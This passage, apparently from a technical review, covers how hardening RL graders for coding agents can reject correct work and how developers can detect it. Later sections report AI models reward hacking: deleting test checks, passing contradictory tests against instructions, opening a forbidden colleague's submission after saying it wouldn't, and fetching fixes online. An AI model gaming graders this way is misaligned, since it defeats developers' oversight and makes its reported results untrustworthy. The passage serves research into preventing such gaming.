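Zhong and colleagues' second experiment shows how much damage such a check can miss. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop kept a patch only if the solver, Gemini 3 Flash, passed at least once. They evaluated the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made three honest attempts at each task. The success rate of its unhinted attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7% after hardening, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. The paper concludes that hardening preserved solver performance, which is true of the relaxed KernelBench grader but not of this result.

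Honest solvers sometimes take shortcuts, but rejecting those attempts seems to explain little of the drop. A judge model flagged only five honest attempts as illegitimate, and the drop was nearly the same without them (75.2% to 64.8%). Some of the other newly rejected attempts may have contained mistakes that the old tests missed. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to graders that accept a narrower range of solutions.

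Their example is the logistic regression patch, which compared gradients and rejected regularised solutions. The program has to find the weights w that minimise a loss L(w), and the gradient ∇L(w) measures how the loss changes with each weight. A common form of regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, so the program minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² instead. Its gradient is then ∇L(w) + λw, which differs from the reference by λw. The comparison therefore rejects the program even if its gradient is correct for the loss it minimises. If the solver happens to write the unpenalised version, its program passes and the loop keeps the patch.

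More intensive hardening stopped more unhinted attacks but also rejected more honest work. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop a second way, with a hacker that couldn't read the grader's code. The honest pass rate fell by 2.2 points in this version and by 14.5 in the full loop, both measured against an original rate pooled over three runs. Unhinted attacks then succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 16.9% after the full loop.

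### Reviewing what counts as done

A patch can pass every run so far by making the task easier, for example by replacing a difficult check with an empty one. The reviewer, who may be a person or a model, therefore compares the old and new graders with the task description.

Zeng and colleagues' model reviewer blocks patches that hide tests, empty them, or weaken a check on behaviour without an equally strong replacement. It also blocks patches that set numerical tolerances narrower than the benchmark's own. Only the tolerance rule directly addresses excessive strictness. The others mainly prevent a fixer from loosening the grader to get a patch accepted.

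Liu and colleagues used a rule better suited to preventing false negatives. Each check they added had to follow from the task description or from established public behaviour, not from how the reference happens to work. The gradient comparison would probably have broken this rule, unless the task had ruled out regularisation.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests of 4,909 tasks under this rule, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of them, once with the old tests and once with the new. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never scored above 55.5% in the first 350 steps. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing exploit patches in training, and the stricter grader helped. But they didn't measure how much correct work the new tests rejected, and they didn't train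 on tests written without the rule, so we don't know how much the rule itself contributed.

Careful reading can also find tests that the reference check can't detect because they copy the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that used reference patches to strengthen SWE-bench tests. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected the tests for all 500 Verified tasks and, in 53 tasks, found new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference. They revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation.

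A reviewer is less likely to notice technical side effects. Someone reading the KernelBench patch would have had to know that load_inline depends on the part of Python that the fixer disabled. Running a program that calls load_inline would have revealed the problem without that knowledge.

### Accepting or reverting

Zeng and colleagues accept a patch only if it makes a real change, the reviewer approves it, no stored solution fails and a fresh solver passes. Otherwise, the last accepted grader stays in place, and the fixer gets the evidence and tries again. They run the review first so that the loop doesn't run a solver on a patch the reviewer has rejected.

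When a stored solution fails the patched grader, the developer should check whether the solution is correct. If it is an exploit or a mistake, the developer should remove it from the set and can keep the patch. If it is correct, the patch needs another revision, even if the exploit it blocks is serious. The developer can pause training on that task in the meantime, which avoids both the exploit and the false negatives.

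The checks also have to run on the exact version of the grader that will be used in training. On KernelBench, the fixer tested and repaired the grader at iteration 11, but later imports overwrote the repair. After merging patches, the developer should repeat the whole procedure, including the attacks, because two patches that work separately may fail together.

### What happens without the checks

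Zeng and colleagues tested how much the checks helped by removing them from the loop. They used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, served as hacker, fixer and solver for up to 15 iterations. For each task, Claude Opus 5 then made three honest attempts and three attacks without hints.

| Checks in the loop | Honest pass rate | Tasks with at least one honest pass | Attacks accepted |
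|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader, no hardening | 93.1% | 96.1% | 69.9% |
| All three checks | 91.2% | 98.0% | 12.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 93.1% | 9.5% |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 98.0% | 9.8% |
| No review | 93.5% | 97.1% | 13.7% |
| None | 71.2% | 73.5% | 7.5% |

Without any checks, the honest pass rate fell by almost 22 points from its original level, and most of the drop came early. After two iterations, it was 74.8%, compared with 92.8% in the loop with all the checks.

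The losses were concentrated on particular tasks. Opus failed every honest attempt on 2 of the 102 tasks with all three checks, and on 27 with none. A policy with the same results in training would get no learning signal from those 27 tasks.

Removing a single check did much less harm. Compared with using all the checks, the honest pass rate was 3.6 points lower without the replay (11 of 306 attempts), which could be chance. One more attempt passed without the fresh solver, and seven more passed without the review. These small gains don't show that the fresh solver and the review are useless. The replay and the fresh solver catch many of the same faults, so either can partly make up for the other. The reviewer's rules mostly protect against weakened checks, so there was little reason to expect removing the review to lower the honest pass rate.

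The checks weren't expensive. Zeng and colleagues estimate that model calls for the full loop cost $1.45 per task, not counting calls for patch review and judging, which they didn't measure.

The results were worse on SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Zeng and colleagues hardened 155 of these tasks with all three checks in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%, compared with a drop of only 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench. Opus 5's rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2% to 90.3%.

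Before the loop started, Zeng and colleagues moved the grader into a separate container. Gemini's rate on SETA was still 92.5% after that change, so the change didn't cause its loss. Luna made all the fresh attempts in the loop, and the loss may have happened because Gemini solves some of these tasks in ways that Luna doesn't. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this. If it is right, a policy that works differently from the loop's solver could suffer a similar loss, which is a reason to include the policy's own solutions in the stored set.

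### How many honest attempts to run

A handful of attempts can reveal a collapse from 98% to 0%, but a drop of 5 or 10 points is much harder to detect. If the developer collects separate attempts before and after the patch, the number needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the honest pass rates before and after. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

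| Honest pass rate before the patch | Attempts per side to detect a 5-point drop | Attempts per side to detect a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 270 | 100 |
| 90% | 680 | 200 |
| 75% | 1,250 | 330 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly three to four times as many attempts. Each row of Zeng and colleagues' comparison has 306 attempts, so only a drop of about seven points or more would be likely to show up. This sample is large enough to establish the damage from removing all the checks, but too small to rank the individual checks.

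The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task usually aren't. Zhong and colleagues' 77 Terminal-Bench tasks gave 231 attempts before hardening and 231 after. Counted by attempt, the drop from 76.1% to 65.2% has a p-value of 0.011, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if hardening had no effect. But each task had its own patched grader, and one bad patch could fail all three attempts. Counted by task, the share with at least one honest pass fell from 84.4% to 74.0%, with a p-value of 0.112. Neither test pairs each task's results before and after hardening, though doing so could have made the comparison more precise.

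Scoring the same submissions under both graders takes far fewer attempts. If a patch newly rejects 5% of honest submissions, the chance that none of n independent honest submissions changes from accepted to rejected is 0.95ⁿ, so 59 submissions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. For a patch that newly rejects 10%, 29 are enough. When a submission does change, the developer can rerun both graders on it to rule out random variation, then read it to see whether it was correct.

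These numbers apply to a single patch. If every task has its own patch, 59 submissions spread over 59 tasks can reveal a problem somewhere in the set, but the one submission per task barely tests that task's patch.

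## Finding false rejections during a training run

A patch that passed every check before training can still reject correct work later, because the policy keeps changing and may write solutions that the checks didn't cover. The first sign is usually a drop in the average reward. But the average also drops when a patch works, because exploits that earned 1 now earn 0, and when the environment starts to fail.

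| Check | Exploits no longer pay | Grader rejects correct work | Environment is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade old rollouts with the new grader | Fewer pass, and the newly rejected ones are bogus | Fewer pass, and some newly rejected ones are correct | Little change, unless the fault is in the grading setup |
| Share of attempts that reach the grader | Steady | Steady | Often falls |
| Pass rate by task | Falls where the exploit worked | Falls where correct solutions use what the patch forbids | Falls where the failing machine or software is in use |
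| Trusted held-out score | Steady or better | May fall behind, slowly | Steady, unless the test shares the environment |

Several causes can act at once, so it helps to measure how much of the drop each one explains.

### Regrading stored rollouts

The quickest check is to run both graders on rollouts from just before the patch. Suppose the old grader accepted 60% of the last rollouts before the patch, and the new one accepts 47% of the first rollouts after it. If the new grader accepts 48% of the pre-patch rollouts, the change in grading explains 12 points of the 13-point drop.

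Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, made this comparison on SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks from GitHub. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks, then repeated the training with extra tests on 143 of them, meant to catch patches that had passed but broke something else. On those 143 tasks, the training reward was about 13 points lower with the extra tests. When the researchers ran the new tests on patches from the first set of runs, the reward fell by about as much. In the two runs they compared, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the change in measurement, and the policy had hardly adapted to the new tests.

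Someone has to read the responses on which the graders disagree to check whether the new verdicts are right, because regrading doesn't show this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty graders, uses the term "exploit candidate" for a response that a buggy grader accepts and a strict one rejects. Some candidates may be correct, so if a developer counts them all as blocked exploits, a patch will seem more effective when it rejects more correct work.

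Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by having two language models label the patches. They deleted every new test that rejected a patch unless both models had labeled that patch incorrect. A separate model then reviewed 30 of the remaining rejections and agreed with all of them, though a sample of that size without an error is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

Comparing the two graders also misses correct work that both reject. To find some of it, the developer can switch off one suspect check and rerun the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this for 142 tasks whose original tests seemed to reject correct fixes. With the suspect assertions disabled, 706 of the 3,613 patches that had received no reward (19.5%) passed. The researchers couldn't clear some of the others this way because they had no automatic method for disabling 104 of the 221 suspect assertions. A patch that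 passes with a check disabled may still be wrong, but only the disputed check had kept it from being rewarded.

Finding false rejections depends on what the run has saved. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out one of their three runs because it had no results for individual tests, and another run was missing some patches. A run should keep each final submission, the result of each check and the version of the grader.

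### Attempts that never got a fair test

Some drops in reward are unrelated to the grader's rules. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for training coding agents, describes a run whose validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Task setup was failing, so only 60 of 172 attempts reached the grader. If the other 112 counted as zeros, they alone would have lowered the score to about 0.19. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the program that read the model's tool calls expected a different format.

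A third run looked similar, but the cause was different. The policy had stopped calling its tools and was writing the commands as ordinary text. The training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, and the average attempt shrank from 19 turns to about one. Setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts in the steps around the collapse. The number of turns alone wouldn't have distinguished this problem from the broken parser, so Du and colleagues also read the attempts.

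Du and colleagues' system logs why each attempt ended and leaves infrastructure failures out of the update. It excluded 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the harness. These failures can also distort comparisons between runs. In one experiment, four runs started from the same model, but their first validation scores differed by up to 2.4 points. When Du and colleagues counted only the tasks that had run, the scores differed by no more than 0.8 points. A developer who ignored such failures could easily mistake the differences they cause for a small effect of a patch.

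IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another agent model, outlines a similar design with a separate rule for faulty graders. The policy learns from its own errors. The training program masks attempts spoiled by the environment or harness, and discards a sample if the evaluator is at fault. Sorting failures this way requires evidence from the execution logs.

### The Avalon-M1 audits

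The most extensive account of monitoring during a run comes from Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For each session, they extracted the tool results, rewards, errors and the reason it ended, then ran four kinds of check:

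- **Rules that should always hold.** They looked for sessions with more than one final result, results accepted after the end, and rewards that weren't finite numbers.
- **Health rates.** They counted the sessions lost to errors in the environment or infrastructure.
- **Signatures of exploits.** They searched for signs such as attempts to read the grader's files or fetch code from hosting sites.
- **Scores.** They looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what the code really did.

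They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run, they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows the categories most relevant to false rejections.

| Problem | Environments fixed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that killed sessions | 49 | Server stalls, memory limits |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | 34 | Swapped arguments, wrong units, tasks that nobody could pass |
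| Hidden results and honest builds blocked | 23 | Security checks that stopped legitimate programs, output limits that hid results |
| Failures of language-model graders | 11 | Missing verdicts, timeouts |

These counts don't give a false negative rate, because they cover environments with at least one fix, however many sessions the fault affected, and an environment can appear in several rows. Misgrading can also favour the policy. The row with 23 environments mixes two problems, so hardening could have blocked honest work in far fewer of them. Zarov and colleagues call these blocks false positives because a security check fired when it shouldn't have, but they are false negatives in the grading of the policy's work.

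The audit was better suited to finding exploits than false rejections. The best three submissions can expose an exploit, but they can't include a correct solution that scored zero. A cluster of identical zeros might indicate a false rejection, but a hard task can also produce one. Anyone copying this method should also review a random sample of low-scoring sessions.

Zarov and colleagues distinguish lost sessions from false zeros. If a session crashes and returns no grade, the developer can retry or drop it. If the environment returns a 0 instead, the policy trains on it as if it were a real failure. They warn that these zeros correlate with behaviour, so they bias learning rather than just adding noise.

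For example, suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, and four of them run a full test suite before submitting. Two of those four run out of memory during the tests, and the environment gives them a reward of 0. Those two get an advantage of −1.73, and the other six get +0.58. Attempts that ran the tests therefore average −0.58 and those that didn't average +0.58, so the policy learns to test its work less.

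Dropping failed sessions is risky because an agent could escape a bad grade by causing a failure. Zarov and colleagues rejected a design that would have aborted grading whenever the isolation around a submission failed, because an agent could have disabled the isolation on purpose.

### Tasks that fell to zero

A patch can make a few tasks impossible without noticeably changing the average pass rate, so the developer should compare pass rates task by task, starting with tasks that the policy used to solve and now never does.

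*VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to grade agents, and found that false rejections were heavily concentrated in some of them. In one batch of 222 graders, about a third rejected everything on their task, and these produced more than 93% of the false rejections. Faults in hand-written patches may be less extreme, but a broken import or a missing file would produce the same pattern.

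A task's pass rate can fall to zero by chance. If the policy solves a task a quarter of the time, a group of eight attempts has no successes with probability 0.75⁸, or 10%. Among 1,000 such tasks, about 100 would have no successes even if nothing had changed, compared with about four if the policy solved each task half the time. Smaller falls are even less informative. In one of Du and colleagues' successful runs, 471 tasks had a lower pass rate at the end than at the start, with a median fall of one attempt in eight. If the new grader rejects all of a task's earlier successes when they are regraded, chance isn't the explanation, and someone can read them to see whether they were exploits.

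Tasks whose reward was zero from the start are harder to judge. Verma describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the task. But in Zhang and colleagues' audit, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected a reasonable fix, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at a wider pool of these never-solved tasks. Of the tasks it still couldn't solve, 79% had such a test, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

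Another way to find false rejections is to state the suspected hidden requirement in the task description. When Zhang and colleagues did this for 154 tasks, the model passed 2.1 more attempts out of eight on average. The average didn't change on 92 unedited tasks they remeasured. On one task, adding a sentence raised the passes from zero to seven out of eight. If stating a requirement raises the pass rate that much, the model could do the work but hadn't known about the requirement.

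Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models for this kind of diagnosis during a run with more than 100 million rollouts. When every attempt in a group failed a software task, "task-health judges" investigated whether the task was really difficult, the requirements were incomplete, the environment was broken or the grading had failed. "Reward-integrity judges" checked whether successful solutions had exploited gaps in the tests, and whether the hidden tests relied on unsupported assumptions. Reflection AI doesn't say how often either kind of judge found a fault or was right, so the report is evidence that a large run can include such checks, but not that they work well.

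Reflection AI looked for more specific signs when preparing science questions. If several attempts agree on an answer other than the reference, the reference may be wrong. If a rejected answer makes sense under another reading of the question, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers get different grades, the judge is unreliable. The company also removed maths and science questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because their reference answers were more likely to be wrong. The same comparison could flag tasks during a run if a strong and a weak model both attempt them.

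Checking only tasks with no successes would miss most of the false negatives that affect the policy, because most of them occur in tasks that the model sometimes solves. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the original tasks, never-solved tasks with a faulty test supplied 0.9% of the groups that produced a learning signal, while sometimes-solved tasks with a faulty test supplied 19.5%. The 19.5% figure may be too high, since counting only the faults that both auditing models confirmed lowers it to 12.2%.

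### Different grades for nearly the same work

One of those tasks asked for a warning that a feature of pandas, a Python data library, was going out of use. The description didn't give the wording, but a hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two accepted attempts had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only that test. The update therefore favoured guessing the wording over fixing the issue. Because some attempts passed, this task would not appear on a list of tasks whose pass rate had fallen to zero.

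Reflection AI searched its rollouts for false rejections by looking for identical or very similar patches that received different grades. Identical patches with different grades point to an unstable test or environment, and grading each patch several more times will confirm this. If two slightly different patches consistently get different grades, the reviewer can focus on the difference between them. Sometimes that difference is a real mistake, since one wrong character can break a program. If the task description allows both versions, the rejection is a false negative.

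The same search works for short answers. Reflection AI found that when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, its judges were inconsistent about accepting a more precise answer, such as 3.51 m/s, or one in centimetres per second. It rewrote such questions to specify units and precision.

### Estimating the false negative rate from a sample

To learn how common false negatives are overall, someone has to check a random sample of rejected responses without relying on the grader. Suppose the grader has rejected 6,000 of 10,000 responses, and a reviewer finds that 30 of 300 sampled rejected responses were correct.

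- The wrong share of rejections is 30/300 = 10%.
- The estimated number of false negatives is 10% of 6,000 = 600.
- The estimated number of correct responses is 4,000 accepted + 600 rejected = 4,600.
- The false negative rate is 600/4,600 = 13%.

With 300 samples, the share of rejections that are wrong could plausibly be between 6.6% and 13.4%, which puts the false negative rate between about 9% and 17%. This calculation assumes that all 4,000 accepted responses were correct. If 10% of them were incorrect, there would be 4,200 correct responses (3,600 accepted and 600 rejected), and the false negative rate would be 14%. Some papers instead report the share of rejections that are right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for instance, measures the probability that a rejected response is truly incorrect, which is 90% here.

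A biased reviewer can change the result more than the sampling error does. Let w be the true wrong share, a the probability that the reviewer recognises a correct response, and b the probability that the reviewer takes an incorrect one for correct. The share that the reviewer reports as correct is then, on average,

reported share = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Each row of the next table is consistent with the same report of 30 in 300.

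| Reviewer | True wrong share | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10% | 13% |
| Misses 10% of correct responses, passes 5% of incorrect ones | 5.9% | 8% |
| Passes 10% of incorrect responses | 0% | 0% |
| Misses a third of correct responses, passes no incorrect ones | 15% | 18% |

Most rejected responses are incorrect, so a reviewer who passes even a small share of incorrect work raises many false alarms. In the second row, about 14 of the 30 are the reviewer's own mistakes. The developer can estimate a and b by mixing in responses already known to be correct or incorrect, without telling the reviewer which they are or what the grader decided. For maths, the known correct responses can be rewritten reference answers like Xin's.

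Zhang and colleagues used a similar control. Two of them judged 45 assertions that the auditing models had flagged as unfair and 30 from tasks that had passed the audit, without knowing which were which. Both said that 33 of the 45 flagged assertions tested a detail the task had left open. One said the same of 3 of the 30 controls, and the other of 1. The models' flags were therefore informative, but at least one judge didn't support about a quarter of them.

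A simple random sample of rejections gives little information about a single patch. If the 10,000 responses come from 1,250 tasks with eight attempts each, and a patch makes ten of those tasks impossible, it causes at most 80 of the 6,000 rejections. A sample of 300 would include about four of them. A better method is to log the reason for each rejection and sample the new check's rejections separately. Suppose the new check caused 500 of the 6,000 rejections. A reviewer finds 60 correct responses in a sample of 150 from these, and 6 in a sample of 150 from the other 5,500. Scaling up from the samples gives an estimated 200 + 220 = 420 false negatives. The new check would account for about 8% of the rejections but nearly half of the false negatives.

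Beam's training included a check that needs this treatment. After a submission passed the tests, a judge model checked it for reward hacking, and any submission it classed as a successful hack got a reward of 0. Such a judge can only turn acceptances into rejections, so any mistake that changes a reward creates a false negative.

The estimate also goes out of date. When Egashira and colleagues trained with the grader that rejected correct answers in English, its false negative rate started near 100% and fell quickly as the policy learned to get around the grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also describe keeping the estimate current by sending about 10% of a rule-based grader's rejections to a small second model throughout the run. That model's mistakes need the same correction as any other reviewer's.

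### A held-out score beside the reward

The patched grader computes the training reward, so the reward can't show whether the patch has helped the policy. The developer can measure this better on a separate set of tasks, with a trusted grader that stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared runs on three sets of 512 tasks, averaging the gains over two software benchmarks and three runs per set.

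| Training tasks | Average training reward | Held-out gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | +1.4 points |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 60.6% | +0.9 points |
| Audited for tests that reject correct fixes | 57.8% | +3.9 points |

The set with the highest training reward had the smallest average gain, although whether it did better or worse than the original set depends on a single run. The audited set matched the original in size and difficulty and did better on both benchmarks. Adding tests to 143 of the audited tasks lowered the reward on those tasks by 13 points but didn't detectably change the held-out scores.

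Held-out scores can be slow to show damage. On 100 development tasks, the policies scored similarly for the first 40 of 80 steps. By the end, those trained on the original tasks had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while those trained on the audited tasks had reached 53.0%. A developer who waited for the scores to diverge would have trained on the faulty tests for half the run, whereas regrading could have exposed them immediately.

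The held-out grader can also be wrong. The benchmarks in this study accept some incorrect patches, so they can't show whether the extra tests taught the policy to write fewer such patches. And if the held-out grader rejects the same correct work as the patched one, the held-out score won't reflect the harm from those rejections. Both problems would be easier to detect if people graded a small, fixed sample of held-out responses without seeing either grader's results.

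## How a too-strict grader rewards new workarounds

GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so when a grader rejects correct answers, the attempts it still accepts get a larger advantage. Suppose a group of eight attempts has three correct solutions, one exploit and four ordinary failures. The original grader accepts the correct solutions and the exploit. The table shows the advantages under that grader and after three possible patches.

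| Grader | Each correct solution | The exploit | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Patch rejects only the exploit | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Patch rejects the exploit and the correct solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch rejects the correct solutions but misses the exploit | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

With the patch in the last row, training strengthens the exploit and makes correct solutions less likely. Three quarters of the positive advantage went to correct work under the original grader, but all of it goes to the exploit under the patched one. J for this group falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and in Rad and colleagues' theory, training makes the policy worse when J is negative.

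The reward curve could easily mislead the developer. The group's average reward first drops from 0.5 to 0.125, as it might if the patch had stopped a common exploit. It then rises as the new exploit spreads, which looks like the policy recovering its skill.

Even a rare exploit can be reinforced. If it appears in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain it. When the grader rejects every honest attempt, correct or not, the other groups provide no learning signal, so every update on that problem strengthens the exploit.

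Most patched graders still accept some correct work. If the grader accepts one of the three correct solutions, perhaps because its format is different, that solution and the exploit each get +1.73. The policy can then recover its reward by writing correct answers in the accepted form or by using the exploit. Whichever it already uses more often is reinforced more often at first. But an exploit that works on every task earns reward across the whole training set, while a correct solution earns it on one problem.

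### Adapting to what the grader accepts

Some adaptations are very easy to learn. If a new extraction rule requires a boxed answer, the policy learns to add the box, just as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to drop the formula code.

The same models found stranger ways around the grader that used a language-detection program to reject English answers. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B misled the program by adding repetitive English words to its responses. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but later than under the format rule, because they first had to learn to get past the program.

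No incorrect answer earned a reward in this experiment, so both models still had to answer correctly. But the reader, who had asked in English, got either Chinese or a cluttered response, a problem that accuracy scores don't measure. The experiment also can't show whether a policy would learn an exploit rather than a harmless adaptation, because this grader had no exploit to find.

Ordinary graders can similarly discourage a model from using a language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) found that an exact-match grader rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese and accepted no incorrect ones. The most affected language differed between models, and the paper attributes each model's rejections to a single formatting habit. It warns that training with this grader would suppress correct reasoning in Japanese. Egashira and colleagues' results on formatting suggest a milder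 outcome, because a model that can drop the habit can keep using the language.

### Exploits that return when correct work earns too little

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. They deliberately let the models edit the code that ran the tests, though the prompt never told the models to do so. A model earned the same reward for passing the tests whether it had solved the problem or disabled the checks.

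On medium and hard problems, both models went through three phases. In roughly the first ten steps, the models edited the tests in many attempts, but most of these attempts failed because the edited tests still contained checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. For the next fifteen steps or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to editing the tests, this time removing the real checks, and this exploit became their dominant strategy. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

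After training, Phi-4-mini used the exploit on 99.9% of test problems when it could, and Llama did so on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% when it was trained without that access.

Wu and Tang suspected that the exploit returned because honest work earned so little reward, and they tested this in two ways. First, they switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return. Second, they limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 in a step of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the exploit.

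This seems to be the closest existing test of false negatives with an exploit available. The limit withheld credit from correct work and left the exploit's reward unchanged, as a too-strict patch might. A false negative would also penalise the correct attempt, so its effect should be stronger, if anything. But the exploit was available from the first step and both models had already tried it, so the experiment shows only that withholding credit can make a model return sooner to an exploit it can easily find.

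A policy doesn't always learn an available exploit, either. Gupta and Joshi list a study by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite the test program but learned to do so in only 2 of the 8 runs that used reinforcement learning alone.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

A patch that rejects every correct solution makes a task impossible to pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks on purpose to see what already trained models would do. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so a model could pass only by violating the description. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

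GPT-5 still passed 76% of the software repair tasks where one test had a wrong expected value, and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On programming-contest problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%.

Some results fit the idea that failure drives models to cheat. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate across all models on the contradictory repair tasks from 33% to 38%. Giving models a way to stop and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, though it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. But models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which fits the idea less well. They may have cheated less on the hard tasks because even cheating on a hard task requires understanding a lot of code.

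A training grader that scores only test results cannot reward an attempt for flagging a faulty test. In the example at the start of this section, an attempt that correctly flagged a faulty test would get −0.38, like any other failure, while the exploit would get +2.65. Training on such a task would therefore discourage flagging, which is the most useful response.

Newer models differ in how often they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden workaround could pass. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's successful cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

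Vaid's experiments also help separate the effect of seeing honest work fail from that of seeing a cheat succeed. Luna agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with 0% when they saw no earlier work. In another experiment, 94% of Luna agents cheated after seeing that the grader had accepted a teammate's cheat. These agents read the results in a shared record and did no training, but the comparison suggests that accepting an exploit does far more to spread it than rejecting honest work does.

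Repeated failure may also change a model's internal state. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks, none involving cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity linked to a task going badly. On impossible coding tasks, this activity rose in Qwen3.6-27B over the ten turns before the model cheated. When the researchers reduced the activity on one task, the cheating rate fell from 97% to 39%. When they increased it on another, the rate rose from 41% to 87%. With the activity reduced, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest fixes for longer.

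This is good evidence that a series of rejections can push Qwen towards cheating within a single attempt. The pattern didn't hold for GPT-OSS-20B, where the activity was also high in runs that failed without cheating and so didn't distinguish them from runs that cheated.

Impossible tests may also exaggerate the problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent may treat an obviously contradictory test as broken and try to repair it. Its tasks look achievable but include an opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 11%, GPT-6 Astra at 47% and Grok 4.7 at 78%. In one protein-design task, a tool rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The model then wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, and opened it in its next action.

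### Training with wrong tests and a working exploit

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) came close to reproducing the last row of the first table in real training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the grader rejected correct programs but accepted several exploits. In some runs the model never learned to use the exploits, but in the others it was using them on about 100% of attempts by the end of training, after only 24 steps.

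Models that had learned the exploits in the coding tasks also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including one in which they could frame a colleague for misconduct. The runs that never learned the exploits showed no such change.

But the wrong tests may not have been the main cause. The prompt hinted at the exploits, which must have made them easier to find. Jose and Stastny also trained models in a version of the environment without the exploits, but not in one with both the exploits and correct tests. A policy might have learned the exploits just as quickly there, since they would have earned the same reward.

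Practice with exploits can also make a policy more likely to cheat on new problems. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded exploits. Its cheating rate on impossible contest problems it hadn't seen rose from 3% to 38%. Developers usually patch an exploit after the policy has found it, so the policy may already have had this kind of practice when the new grader is introduced. If the patch also rejects correct work, it could do more harm than the same mistake would have done at the start of training.

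### Blocking one route can open another

A patch can lead a policy to a new exploit even if it doesn't reject any correct work. In the Avalon-M1 run, Zarov and colleagues found that agents could read the fix for some software repair tasks in the project's version history, so they removed that part of the history. In one audit after the change, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or the fix from the internet. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, while the others averaged 0.05.

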